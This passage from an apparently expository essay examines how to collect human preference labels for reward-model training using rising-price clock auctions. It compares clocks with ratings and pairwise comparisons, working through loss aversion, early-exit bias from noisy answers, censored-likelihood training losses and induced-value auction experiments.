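Suppose next that the rater can inspect the code before deciding. How much effort inspection deserves depends on the price. If the developer offers the swap at a fixed price of 35 cents, an uninformed rater gains nothing on average from buying. A rater who inspects the code buys only when it works, and gains 25 cents half the time, so inspection is worth 12.5 cents. At 20 cents, an uninformed rater would buy anyway for an average gain of 15 cents. Inspection raises that to 20 cents, so it is worth only 5 cents. At 5 cents or 80 cents, inspection is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the rater's decision. At $15 an hour, 12.5 cents pays for 30 seconds of reading, and 5 cents pays for 12 seconds.

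A clock arguably reduces the effort needed from raters. Brown University's lecture notes *Single-Parameter Ascending Auctions* (2025) point out that people rarely have a precise number in mind for what something is worth to them. They may still be able to say whether they would pay a given price. A rater who can see that A is worth well over 20 cents can say yes at 20 without deciding between 40 and 60. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation* finds that the mechanisms it studies can have dominant strategies only if they resemble an ascending auction in which bidders need just two actions. In the auction it proposes, any sequence of price levels preserves the dominant strategy, so the designer can put the steps where values are likely to lie.

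This saves effort on the easy steps. But unless the clock stops first, it reaches prices at which the rater is torn, and the rater then has to think hard to give an accurate exit price.

Compte and Jehiel give a different reason to expect more learning in a clock auction. In their model, some bidders know their values and others can pay to learn theirs. In a sealed second-price auction with enough bidders, nobody pays to learn, because the chance of winning is too small. In a clock auction, everyone sees how many rivals remain, so an uninformed bidder can wait and pay only if a single rival is left. There is therefore a positive probability that someone pays to learn, however many bidders there are.

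Waiting also distorts exit prices. In their numerical example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an uninformed bidder expects 0.5, and learning costs 0.025. The bidder is willing to stay until 0.55 without learning, to see whether the competition weakens. Treating that exit price as the bidder's value would overstate the expected value by 10 per cent.

The advantage depends on seeing rivals leave. When exits are secret and there are enough bidders, Compte and Jehiel find an equilibrium in which uninformed bidders learn nothing, as in the sealed auction, because a rising price can only be bad news. A lone rater has no rivals to watch, but waiting still helps slightly on the clock above, because the clock may stop at a low price, where inspecting the code matters little. Inspection is worthwhile at a cost of up to 3.1 cents if the rater must decide before the clock starts, and up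 to 3.5 cents if the rater can wait until the price reaches 20. At $15 an hour, the difference is about one second of reading.

The format may also affect what people learn. *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (2009) studies a bidder whose rivals can see whether she has done research. She may learn more about the part of the value that all bidders share, and less about the part that is personal to her, in a sealed second-price auction than in an open one. If the same held for raters, a rising-price clock with rivals would encourage them to put more effort into working out their own tastes and less into checking facts.

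When thinking takes effort, the clock also loses its dominant strategy, because the best moment to start thinking depends on how long the others stay in. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, look for auctions that still have one. They assume that people can learn only about their own values, that the auction involves no randomness, and that losers pay nothing. Under these assumptions, a series of take-it-or-leave-it offers, made to one person at a time, always has a dominant strategy. In some settings, such a series can produce every outcome that any auction with a dominant strategy can.

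A person who faces one fixed price only has to ask whether learning more could change the decision enough to justify the effort, and other people's actions don't affect the answer. A developer could use this by drawing a price at random and announcing it before the rater starts reading. The rater would then know how carefully to read, but the developer would get a single yes or no instead of an interval, and at many prices the rater would have no reason to read at all.

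When reading takes too much effort, truthful answers can be worse than no answers. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* proves this for the random-price mechanism with an example in which a product is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, with equal chances. Finding out which costs more than 1, so nobody does, but everyone gets a free clue. In one state of the world the clue reveals the person's value, and in the other it is positive for everybody. The two states are equally likely, and people aren't told which one they are in. Someone with a positive clue expects the product to be worth 2/3 to them and truthfully reports that, while someone with a negative clue reports 0. The average report is about 1/3 in the first state and 2/3 in the second, but the true average is 1/2 in both, so a planner would do better to assume 1/2 than to use the reports.

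A rising-price clock would give the same result, because people would drop out at 0 or 2/3. For raters, a confident tone could be the free clue, since it sometimes goes with a better answer and sometimes appears on every answer.

The paper adds a bet in which people predict the average value that the others will state before stating their own, and the planner pays them for accuracy. This gives people a reason to learn their own values if doing so would help them predict the average. With large enough bonuses, there is an equilibrium in which people keep learning until their remaining errors are nearly uncorrelated, so the errors cancel out in a large average. The estimate approaches the one that fully informed people would have given in favourable equilibria, and is at least as good as one made without asking anyone in every equilibrium. These guarantees hold only as the number of participants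 grows without limit, whereas a pair of responses is usually compared only once. They also place no cap on the bonuses.

The bet works for averages but not for many other quantities. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* proves that no mechanism can provide even the weaker guarantee for the share of people who would pay a given price. The share of raters who prefer A to B is the share who would pay more than zero to swap B for A, so this result applies to it too. When reading takes effort, average willingness to pay is in this respect easier to elicit than the choice frequencies that the Bradley-Terry model describes.

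### Expectations and attachment

So far, we have assumed that the swap has a value, known or unknown, that doesn't depend on how the rater is asked about it. Loss aversion undermines this assumption. A rater who has come to expect the better response may feel that not getting it is a loss, and will then pay more to avoid that loss.

Von Wangenheim (2019), in *English versus Vickrey Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders*, works out the effect on sealed second-price auctions and ascending clocks. Bidders compare what they get with what they expected, giving pleasant surprises a weight of η and disappointments a larger weight of λη. Suppose first that they feel this way about the object but not about money. A bidder with value θ, whose bid wins with probability H, submits a sealed bid of

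b = θ × (1 + η(1 − H) + ληH)

The more likely a bidder is to win, the worse losing would feel, so bidders with high values exaggerate most. In a rising-price auction, such a bidder would like to commit to an equally aggressive plan but wouldn't follow through, because as the price rises and the rival stays in, the chance of winning shrinks and the bidder grows less attached to the object. The bidder therefore can't credibly plan to exit at any price above θ × (1 + η).

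The table applies the formulas to two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 80 cents, with η = 0.3 and λ = 4, the parameters von Wangenheim uses in several illustrations. The clock has many equilibria, and the last column shows the one bidders like best.

| Value (cents) | Sealed bid (cents) | Exit price on the clock (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 70.0 | 41.0 |
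| 60 | 118.5 | 78.0 |

The clock's exit prices are closer to the true value than the sealed bids in every row. But training on prices depends on their relative sizes, especially if the developer rescales each rater's amounts as Whitfill and Slocum do, and the clock distorts relative sizes more. When one value is three times another, the sealed bid is 3.9 times as high and the exit price is 5.9 times as high. In another equilibrium, all the bidders leave at 1.3 times their value, and rescaling would remove the distortion completely. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a developer would get.

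The sealed-bid formula also covers a lone rater facing a random price, because it depends only on the chance of winning. If the price is equally likely to be anything up to $1, a rater who values the swap at 35 cents bids about 66 cents. If the range extends to $2, the same rater bids about 54 cents, because any given bid is less likely to win. On a clock, the ceiling on the rater's exit price is 45.5 cents for both ranges, although exits below the ceiling can still vary with the range. Von Wangenheim cites an experiment in which Banerji and Gupta changed the range of the random price, and bids moved in the predicted direction.

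These predictions depend on unsettled details of psychology. If bidders don't revise their expectations during the auction, the clock and the sealed bid give identical results. If they feel losses of money as strongly as losses of objects, the ceiling on the clock falls from 1.3 times the value to 0.59 times. The Brown University notes suggest the opposite effect, in which a bidder who is currently winning becomes attached to the object and bids more than it is worth. That account fits open auctions with a visible leader better than a clock auction, where nobody is ahead until the end.

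Auctions for money prizes are a poor test of these effects. The model treats gains and losses of objects separately from gains and losses of money, but bidders may not do so when the object is a sum of money. *Loss aversion and competition in Vickrey auctions* accordingly predicts that the number of bidders should affect bids for real objects but not bids for prizes whose value the experimenter sets.

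Attitudes to risk give the clock a clearer advantage. Expected utility theory assumes that people judge a gamble by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, but in experiments they systematically depart from this. Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic consistency, revelations in auctions and the structure of preferences*, show that people bid their value in a sealed second-price auction if and only if they maximise expected utility. Leaving a clock at one's value requires only a weaker condition, which Karni and Safra (1988), in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, call betweenness: if someone prefers one gamble to another, they rank any random mixture of the two between them.

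To see why this is enough, suppose a cautious rater would pay at most 30 cents for the swap worth either 10 or 60 cents. Once the price reaches 30, a rater who stays will either buy at 30 or more or leave later with nothing. Neither outcome is better than leaving now, so under betweenness no random mixture of them is better either. Below 30, the same reasoning favours staying, whatever the other bidders do. Betweenness fails for people who strictly prefer a mixture of two equally good gambles to either one, and their exit prices may not reveal their values. Even when betweenness holds, the clock measures what the gamble is worth to this rater, so the 30-cent label combines the quality of the response with the rater's dislike of risk.

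### Values that the question creates

Sometimes a rater has no existing value to report truthfully. Someone who has never thought about what a better explanation of the blue sky is worth may settle on an amount only because they are asked about 10 cents, then 20, then 30. If the questions had started at 50 cents, the same person might have settled on more. Experiments on anchoring in purchases measure the size of such effects.

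The dominance theorem takes the rater's value as given and shows that the rater should leave when the price reaches it. This still holds when the question itself produces the value, but the theorem gives no reason to trust one value over another. A rater who leaves at 40 cents on one version of the clock and at 70 cents on another may have played the dominant strategy both times.

Auction theorists state the missing assumption explicitly. Thompson and Leyton-Brown define a property called preference-formation independence, which requires that the mechanism play no part in how people form their preferences. Von Wangenheim notes that the standard method of mechanism design assumes people's values don't depend on the mechanism, and breaks down when the mechanism creates expectations that change those values.

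A single answer can't show whether the rater already had a value for the swap or formed one in response to the question. To test this, a developer could run two versions of the clock with different starting prices and give some raters more time and information than others. If raters can discover what the swap is worth, the answers from the two versions should get closer as raters learn more. If the gap stays the same, the values probably depend partly on how the question is asked.

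Ratings and comparisons have the same problem as the rising-price clock. A rater has no more of a ready-made opinion that an explanation deserves a 4 out of 5 than that it is worth 35 cents. Constructed values are therefore no reason to go back to five-point scales. But the case for preferring the clock rested on a theorem, and where the theorem gives no guidance, the clock has to be judged by the stability of its answers, like any other format.

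Framing can change a rater's exit price without changing which response they prefer. Suppose that different framings lead a rater to value a swap at anything from 20 to 70 cents. A is better throughout, so a comparison gives the same answer every time, while the exit price varies by up to 50 cents. If the responses are nearly equal and the value ranges from −10 to 20 cents, the comparison can flip too. Comparisons are therefore most robust when one response is much better, which is also when they reveal least about how much better it is. The clock is useful because it measures the size of that difference, but framing can change the measurement.

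The developer might be able to correct some of the disturbance. Suppose that a rater's exit price is 70 per cent of the amount they would settle on after long reflection, plus 30 per cent of the starting price. If every clock starts at 10 cents, swaps that the rater would value at 10 and 60 cents after reflection get exit prices of 10 and 45 cents. Even if the rater's answers were perfectly repeatable, the larger improvement would look 4.5 times as valuable as the smaller one, when it should look 6 times as valuable. Drawing the starting price at random would not remove its pull on the exit price, but the developer could estimate the strength of that pull by comparing exit prices from different starting prices, and then subtract it. This works only if the pull is about equally strong for all raters and prompts. Surveys that raise a price step by step can help to check whether it is.

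## How answering errors become measurement errors

Even raters whose values don't shift with the wording or starting price make mistakes. They misread a price, lose patience, or judge a close call differently from one moment to the next. The same mistakes cause different measurement errors in a rating, a comparison and a rising-price clock.

### Noise in each format

A simple model of a rating adds two errors to the quality v of the response:

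rating = v + a + e

Here a is the rater's tendency to score high or low, and e is a fresh error on each response. Suppose both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 points for a across raters and 0.7 for e, and A is truly one point better than B. If one rater scores both responses, a cancels out and the scores rank A below B about 16 per cent of the time. If two raters score one response each, a doesn't cancel and this happens about 21 per cent of the time.

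In a pairwise comparison the habit a always cancels out. The Bradley-Terry model with an explicit noise level s is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / s))

so mistakes are common when the responses are close and rare when they are far apart. Sun and colleagues conclude from their analysis of this model that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. With s = 1, mistaking a choice frequency of 50 per cent for 51 changes the estimated gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98 per cent for 99 changes it by 0.70.

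A clock is a run of such choices, each between the swap and an amount of money. Let v now be the value of swapping B for A. The natural model for a rater who is still in at price p is

P(leave at p) = 1 / (1 + exp((v − p) / s))

The run ends at the first "leave", so a rater who leaves by mistake at 4 cents never gets to answer at 5, while one who stays by mistake at 12 cents can still leave at 13.

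### Why noisy raters leave too early

If a swap is worth 10.5 cents and the price rises from 1 cent in 1-cent steps, a rater who made no errors would stay at 10 and leave at 11, and the midpoint of that interval would equal the swap's value. The table shows the results, with s = 2, for a noisy rater who judges every price afresh.

| Price (cents) | Chance of leaving if still in | Share of raters who leave at this price | Share gone by this price |
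|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1% rising to 6% | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| 7 | 15% | 12% | 33% |
| 8 | 22% | 15% | 48% |
| 9 | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| 10 | 44% | 15% | 80% |
| 11 | 56% | 11% | 91% |
| 12 | 68% | 6% | 97% |

At every price up to 10 cents, the rater is more likely than not to answer correctly. But any mistake at these prices ends the run, and there are ten chances to make one, so about 80 per cent of raters leave at 10 cents or below. The median exit is 9 cents, and the average label, using midpoints, is 7.8 cents.

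The size of the error depends on the value, so adding a constant to every label would not correct it. Under the same assumptions, swaps worth 4.5, 10.5 and 20.5 cents get average labels of 2.9, 7.8 and 17.7. The largest swap is worth 4.6 times as much as the smallest, but its average label is 6.2 times as large.

Smaller steps seem like an obvious way to measure more precisely. If errors are independent at each step, they make the bias worse, because they add more chances to leave early:

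| Step (cents) | Median exit (cents) | Share leaving at 10 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 62% |
| 1 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | over 99% |

Perception researchers met this problem in the method of limits, in which an experimenter raises the strength of a sound or light step by step until the person reports noticing it. Herrick (1968), in *Relationships Among Assumptions of the Method of Limits*, showed that rising series give thresholds that are too low on average, that falling series give thresholds that are too high, and that finer steps widen the gap. Herrick (1969), in *Psychophysical Methodology*, derived this gap from probability alone, without any psychological bias, assuming only that stronger stimuli get more yes answers. Early exits from a rising-price clock are therefore not in themselves evidence of timid or strategic bidding, which matters for interpreting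 the underbidding that some auction experiments report.

Herrick's results also suggest a correction. For symmetric errors, the average over rising and falling series matches the average from single questions at fixed levels. A developer could start half the raters with response A and offer them a falling payment to go back to B. With prices falling from 20 cents, the table above is mirrored and the median exit is 12. The midpoints for the rising and falling medians are 8.5 and 12.5, which average 10.5. This works only if raters value A the same when selling it as when buying it.

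### One error per item

The early-exit bias depends on the rater judging each price afresh. A rater might instead misjudge the swap once, when reading the responses, and then answer every price consistently with that judgement. Someone who values a 10.5-cent swap at about 12 cents will stay at 9, 10 and 11 cents, with no new chance of a mistake at each price.

If the misjudged value follows a logistic distribution centred on 10.5 with the same scale of 2, the chance that a rater rejects any single price, taken alone, is the same as before. At 10 cents, for example, it is still 44 per cent. But now those 44 per cent are the only raters who exit at 10 cents or below, whereas before 80 per cent did. The median exit is 11, which is correct, and finer steps do not make it less accurate.

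Repeating the clock might not show the developer which kind of rater they have. Exit prices have a standard deviation of 2.5 cents when errors are independent at each step and 3.6 cents when each rater makes one error per run, so the clock looks more consistent in the independent case, where it is biased. Herrick's derivation implies that finer steps reduce the spread further while moving the average further from the true value.

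Varying the step size is a better test. If raters exit at lower prices when the steps get finer, their errors are at least partly independent. This affects how the developer should read the data. Assuming s = 2, the value that best explains an exit at 9 cents is 8.5 if the rater made one error and stuck to it, and 10.3 if the errors were independent. Real raters probably do some of both, since a rater who remembers saying yes at 8 has a reason to say yes at 9 but may still waver near their limit.

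Inertia could offset some of the bias. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) models noisy choices between an incumbent and a proposal, with a factor that can favour the incumbent. If staying in is the incumbent as the price rises, and the factor halves the chance of leaving at every step, the median exit in the example rises from 9 to 10. But inertia also keeps some raters in at prices well above their value, because their chance of leaving at each step is only one half even when the price is very high.

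### Careless slips

Careless errors have the same asymmetry. Suppose a rater's value is above all 20 prices on a clock, but the rater accidentally presses "leave" at 2 per cent of steps. The chance of getting through all 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, so a third of such raters leave too early. With only five steps, about a tenth would. In pairwise comparisons, a 2 per cent slip rate spoils only 2 per cent of the answers.

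Slips distort large values most, because a rater with a high value has to answer more questions without slipping. Slips therefore narrow the gap between large and small labels, while the wavering in the earlier example widened it. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell how much each has affected them.

Asking raters to confirm before they leave is an easy remedy. If the second press has an independent 2 per cent chance of a slip, fewer than 1 per cent of raters leave by accident over 20 steps. The confirmation doesn't weaken the proof of obvious dominance, because raters can still leave at every price without penalty.

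Asking for confirmation also reduces errors from wavering, but only if the rater reconsiders instead of confirming out of habit. In the 10.5-cent example, requiring two independent decisions to leave moves the median exit from 9 to 11 cents and the average label from 7.8 to 10.7. The result is this close to 10.5 partly by luck, since the median drops to 10 with half-cent steps.

### When the clock stops first

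Statisticians call an observation censored when it gives only a lower limit, as happens when the price stops rising while the rater is still saying yes. In a rising-price auction, the winner's value is always censored, because the price stops when the last rival drops out, which shows only that the winner was willing to pay at least that much.

Ignoring the winners biases the average downward, because they have the highest values. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the lowest, middle and highest values average 25, 50 and 75. The developer sees only the lower two bidders exit, at an average of 37.5, while the average value for all three is 50.

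An ordinary clock auction leaves much more unobserved when bidders revise their plans as rivals leave. *A Proxy Bidding Mechanism that Elicits all Bids* (Engelmann and Wolfstetter, 2005) describes a bidder's strategy as a set of quitting rules, with a new rule taking effect after each exit. Over the whole auction, n bidders use (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 rules, but the clock reveals only n − 1 of them, the lowest at each stage. That is two of five rules with three bidders, and nine of 54 with ten.

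To observe limits that an ordinary clock auction hides, Engelmann and Wolfstetter had each bidder give a neutral proxy a price limit at which to quit, and let the remaining bidders change their limits after the first exit. They ran 40 auctions with each of seven groups of three students. Every student received a private number from 1 to 60, and the prize was worth the sum of the three numbers. In equilibrium, bidders lower their limits after a rival quits. Students lowered 72 per cent of their limits in the first ten auctions and 91 per cent in the last ten. An ordinary clock auction would not have shown this learning, because it never records both the original and the revised limit for the same person.

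The missing data also changed the apparent direction of learning. The lowest first-stage limits, which an ordinary clock would have revealed, moved towards a naive rule of adding 60 to one's own number, while the other limits moved away from it. The trend towards the rule was only marginally significant. This comparison assumes that people give a proxy the same limits they would follow themselves, which Engelmann and Wolfstetter did not test. Because everyone in this setting shares one unknown value, revisions also matter much more than they would for a rater judging alone.

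With a single rater, the secret stopping price censors the data by cutting runs short, more often when the value is high. If a developer uses the draw described earlier on equal numbers of swaps worth 35 and 80 cents and discards the unfinished runs, the average label is 47 cents when it should be 57.5. If the developer instead records the stopping price as the value of each unfinished run, the two swaps get average labels of about 30 and 50 cents, which shrinks the difference between them by more than half.

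The standard solution is to train on the probability of what the developer actually observed. Take the rater who makes one error per item, and let F(p) be the chance that this rater's perceived value is below p:

F(p) = 1 / (1 + exp((v − p) / s))

If a rater stays at price q and exits at the next price p, the probability of that outcome is F(p) − F(q). If the rater accepts price c and the clock stops there, the probability is 1 − F(c). In a reward model, r(A) − r(B) replaces v, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

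Suppose a clock stops at 12 cents with the rater still in, and the model predicts a value of 10.5. The observation then has a probability of 0.32 and a loss of 1.14. Raising the prediction to 13 lowers the loss to 0.47, and raising it to 20 lowers it to 0.02. Beyond that the loss hardly changes, as it should, because the run provides no evidence for choosing between 20 and 40. Squared error with a label of 12 would wrongly pull a prediction of 20 down toward 12.

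The ordinary comparison is a special case of this loss. At a price of zero, accepting the swap means preferring A to B, and 1 − F(0) is the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore train one model on comparisons, single-price questions, and full rising-price clocks together.

The method requires that the stopping price carry no information about the value beyond what the model includes. An independent random draw ensures this, but a price set by rivals may not. The method also requires the correct error model. If errors are independent at each step, the probability of an exit at 9 is the chance of leaving at 9 multiplied by the chances of staying at each of the eight lower prices. Using F(9) − F(8) instead leaves the early-exit bias in the trained model.

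### Eleven questions, five or one

On a clock with 20 prices, a rater whose value is 10.5 cents and who makes no mistakes answers 11 questions. Bisection finds the same interval in four or five questions by asking first about a price near the middle and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. If the rater answers 2 per cent of questions wrongly, at most 10 per cent of bisection runs contain a mistake, and the mistakes can go in either direction. But a mistake on the first question can cause a large error, because it rules out the half of the range that contains the rater's value.

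Bisection is one of many adaptive procedures, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Treutwein (1995) reviewed those used in perception research and found "a bewildering variety". Their theoretical advantages do not always appear when people answer the questions. Simpson introduced an adaptive method that was less biased and more efficient than fixed levels in simulations with fewer than 40 trials, but there was no difference in an experiment in which people judged numbers of dots.

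Bisection also weakens raters' incentive to answer truthfully. If the developer charges the last price in the search, a rater gains by refusing early prices to bring later ones down. Drawing the purchase price independently removes that motive, but truthful answering, though still dominant, is no longer obviously dominant. For example, a rater whose value is 8 cents and who truthfully refuses a first price of 10 cents may end up with nothing, while accepting it might have led to a purchase at 1 cent.

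Giving each rater a single random price avoids both problems. This is a clock with one step, so truthful answers are obviously dominant, and the rater doesn't have repeated chances to leave early. In lecture notes on perception experiments, Tan and Pizlo (2005) consider questions at preset levels more reliable than the method of limits. They add that the experimenter has to know roughly where the threshold is to choose the levels.

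A developer who already knows roughly what the swap is worth to raters needs fewer answers. Suppose that many raters judge the swap worth 10.5 cents, each making one error with s = 2. Matching the precision of 100 complete clocks takes about 340 single answers at random prices from 1 to 20 cents, but only about 133 if every price is near 10.5. The 100 clocks take about 1,100 answers, so single answers at random prices provide roughly three times as much information per answer as the clocks do.

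The ranking can reverse when the methods are compared by hours of work. If reading the two responses takes a minute and answering at each price takes two seconds, the 100 clocks take 2.3 hours, the 340 single answers take 5.9, and bisection would take 1.9. The clock's extra questions add little time when reading takes up most of it, which is likely with the long responses that language models produce. The developer does get fewer pairs for the same time, since 2.3 hours would be enough for single answers on about 132 different pairs.

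### When to compare and when to ask for a number

Extra detail in an answer is only useful if it doesn't bring too much extra noise. Shah and colleagues turn this into a condition for choosing between scores and comparisons. In their model, a score equals the item's quality plus a normal error with standard deviation σc. A comparison adds a normal error with standard deviation σ to the difference between two qualities and reports only the sign. (This is the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model with a normal one.)

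Suppose that n answers are spread evenly over d items. With scores, the best achievable mean squared error per item is

σc² × d/n

With comparisons it lies between

0.0008κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is a known limit on how far any quality lies from the average. All three expressions shrink in the same way as answers accumulate. The better format therefore depends on σ, σc and B, and not on the size of the dataset. Collecting more answers does not eventually favour scores just because each one contains more digits.

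However, the theorem gives a very loose practical threshold. When B and σ both equal 1, κ is about 0.022. Comparisons are then certain to do better only if the error variance of scores is about 10,000 times that of comparisons, and scores are certain to do better only if the error variance of comparisons is tens of thousands of times that of scores. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of each format in a small pilot with known answers.

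Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported different figures from their 2014 paper in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) and its journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The error rate for scores in the city-distance task, which had been the most dramatic example of comparisons' advantage, fell from 46 per cent to 20, while the rate for comparisons stayed at 17. The median time for scores in that task fell from 305 seconds to 144. Scores also did slightly better than comparisons for advertising taglines, with 42 per cent disagreement against 44, so comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks instead of all seven.

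All versions report what happened when the researchers estimated qualities from the answers of five random workers per format, 100 times over:

| Task | Squared error, scores | Squared error, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.129 | 0.277 |
| City distances | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.085 | 0.547 |
| Piano notes | 0.508 | 0.444 | 0.304 | 0.513 |

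Comparisons ordered the items better than ratings did every time, and had about half the squared error for distances. Shah and colleagues attribute the near tie on spelling to the two formats being similarly noisy in that task. The revised figures weaken this explanation, because the gap in raw errors is 2 percentage points for spelling and only 3 for distances. Differences in how workers use numbers, which the score model leaves out, may account for some of the remaining difference between the tasks.

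The 2015 paper also analyses a format close to the clock, in which people report the difference between two items as a number, with an error of standard deviation τ. One comparison of two nearly equal responses gives as much information about their difference as a reported number with an error variance of (π/2)σ², or about 1.57σ². One unbiased exit price is therefore more informative than one comparison if τ is below about 1.25σ.

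If answering takes most of the time, it is fairer to match a clock with eleven questions against eleven comparisons, and τ then has to be below 0.38σ. If reading takes a minute and each answer takes two seconds, τ has to be below 1.09σ. A comparison is the clock's question at a price of zero, so τ should be at least roughly equal to σ, plus any noise from weighing text against money. On these assumptions, only a little of that noise would push τ over the 1.09σ limit.

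Comparisons do best when the two responses are nearly equal. If A is better than B by 2σ, so that raters choose it 98 per cent of the time, the limit on τ for equal working time rises to 2.4σ. A clock is therefore most likely to help on pairs where everyone agrees which response is better and the developer wants to know by how much.

All of these limits assume that exit prices are right on average. Early exits break that assumption, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. In the 10.5-cent example, a single clock run has a mean squared error of about 13 whether the rater's errors are independent at each step or made once per item. Averaging ten raters reduces it to 1.3 if the errors are made once per item, but only to 7.7 if they are independent at each step, because the bias remains. A pilot for a clock therefore has to measure bias as well as spread, which requires swaps whose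 true value the developer knows, as in laboratory auctions where the experimenter assigns the values.

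## Auction experiments with values set by the experimenter

In an induced-value experiment, the experimenter tells each participant what a prize is worth to them, say $70, and pays the winner that amount minus the auction price. Someone who leaves a rising-price auction at $64 has therefore made an error of exactly $6. Because the prize is money, researchers don't have to work out whether the participant misunderstood the rules or just didn't want the prize.

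Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) were the first to show, using values set by the experimenter, that people follow the dominant strategy more closely in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction. Bidders tended to bid above their values in the sealed auction but to drop out near their values in the clock auction. Kagel and colleagues thought the sealed format makes it hard for bidders to see that the only extra wins from bidding above their values are unprofitable.

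Their comparison was small, with only two groups of bidders in each format. As Li points out, a long series of auctions among the same few people provides few independent observations.

### Sealed bids against a clock

Li repeated the comparison in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups used sealed bids and half used the clock. Each person's value for the prize was one group-wide draw between $10 and $110 plus a private amount between $0 and $20. People knew only their own total, so if the group draw was $62 and a member's private amount was $8, that member saw only the $70.

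In the clock auction, the price in this example would start at $50, the highest multiple of $25 below the group draw. The price then rose while a display showed how many bidders remained. In the sealed auction, everyone had 90 seconds to enter a bid of up to $150. The instructions explained the rules but gave no advice on how to bid. After each round, people saw the bids and their own profit. They played ten ordinary rounds, then ten rounds of the less familiar version in which a secret amount of up to $3 is added to the price.

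A clock auction ends before we can see when the winner would have quit, so Li measured the difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The table also gives the average error of everyone except the highest bidder, which can be calculated from totals in the paper's appendix.

| Rounds | Second-highest bid, sealed | Second-highest bid, clock | Each bidder except the highest, sealed | Each bidder except the highest, clock |
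|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $8.04 | $3.19 | $11.71 | $3.39 |
| 6 to 10 | $4.99 | $1.77 | $5.15 | $1.63 |
| 1 to 5, with secret amount | $3.99 | $1.83 | $5.96 | $1.86 |
| 6 to 10, with secret amount | $3.69 | $1.29 | $4.73 | $1.55 |

The clock's errors are less than half as large in every row, and all of the differences are statistically significant. The differences are also large compared with the roughly $4 a winner would expect to earn if everyone bid their value. The last two columns are more relevant to preference data, because a developer would train on every rater's answer, not just the one that sets a price. In those columns, the clock cuts the error by about two thirds.

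The clock took longer. An ordinary round lasted 113 seconds on average, although people were not making decisions for all of that time.

Li's data also help test whether bidders make independent errors at each price, which would cause early exits. Li simulated bidders who make such errors in a smaller auction with 80 prices, and their errors were larger on the clock than with sealed bids at every noise level. The students' errors were smaller on the clock. Their last exit was on average between 2 and 78 cents above the second-highest value. This measure can miss early exits because it ignores the people who left first, but the result is still hard to reconcile with independent errors. With 25-cent steps, the bidder in the example has to get through 80 steps between $50 and $70. If such bidders had even a 2 per cent chance of leaving by accident at each step, only a fifth of them would get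 that far.

One likely reason is that the students had to act only once, to leave, rather than answer 80 separate questions. The price rose by itself, and they stayed in by default. A rater who has to click "yes" at every price has many more chances to make a mistake or lose patience, so the students' accuracy may not predict how accurate such a rater would be. A developer would do better to let the price rise until the rater presses a button.

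### Five versions of the same auction

Bidders in Li's clock auction watch the price rise, answer while it is rising, and see rivals leave, none of which happens in a sealed-bid auction. Only answering live makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, so comparing the two auctions cannot show whether obvious dominance is what helped.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated the three differences by running five versions of the auction with 340 people in Berlin. They used the same values and screens, and a translation of the same instructions.

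| Version | How people bid | What they watch | Is bidding one's value obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sealed bid | One number | Nothing before the result | No |
| Sealed bid, then a blind clock | One number | The price rising | No |
| Sealed bid, then a full clock | One number | The price rising and rivals leaving | No |
| Live blind clock | Stay or leave | The price rising | Yes |
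| Live full clock | Stay or leave | The price rising and rivals leaving | Yes |

In the versions with both a sealed bid and a clock, the computer used each bid as an automatic exit price, and bidders could only watch. To make the comparison fair, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch treated any sealed bid below the clock's starting price as equal to that price, since bidders in a live clock auction cannot exit at a lower one.

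The plain sealed bid and the live full clock closely reproduced the American results. In the rounds after the first three, showing a blind clock after a sealed bid removed about half of the difference in error between those two formats. Letting people answer live on the blind clock removed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Showing rivals' exits during live bidding removed the rest, almost 40 per cent.

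These shares depend on the order in which the features are added. Showing exits after a sealed bid, before adding live answering, removed 25 per cent of the difference. That leaves about a quarter for live answering once exits are visible, so live answering seems to help more when exits are visible.

The effect of visible exits is puzzling, because a rival's exit gives the person watching no information about what the prize is worth to them. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch looked for an explanation afterwards and found one hint in the live full clock, where people's errors were about €1.55 smaller if a rival's exit in the previous auction had been within €2 of their own value. The other four versions showed no such pattern. Perhaps seeing someone else leave at about the right moment makes people think about why that moment is right.

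A lone rater has no rivals to watch, so a one-person clock would lose this part of the benefit. The other large part comes from watching a price rise and does not require live answers. A developer could ask the rater for one number, then show a price rising until it reaches the randomly drawn level. This would take one answer instead of ten or more and would give an exact number even when the drawn price is low.

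However, nobody in the Berlin experiment bid alone, and the evidence on lone bidders is less encouraging. Brown, Liu and Tsoi tested a one-person descending clock and found it no more accurate than the random-price mechanism, although its users watched a moving price. The random-price mechanism left clear room for improvement. Zhang cites an experiment by Cason and Plott (2014) in which people used it to price a card they knew was worth $2, and five out of six named the wrong price on their first attempt.

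### The first round and the direction of errors

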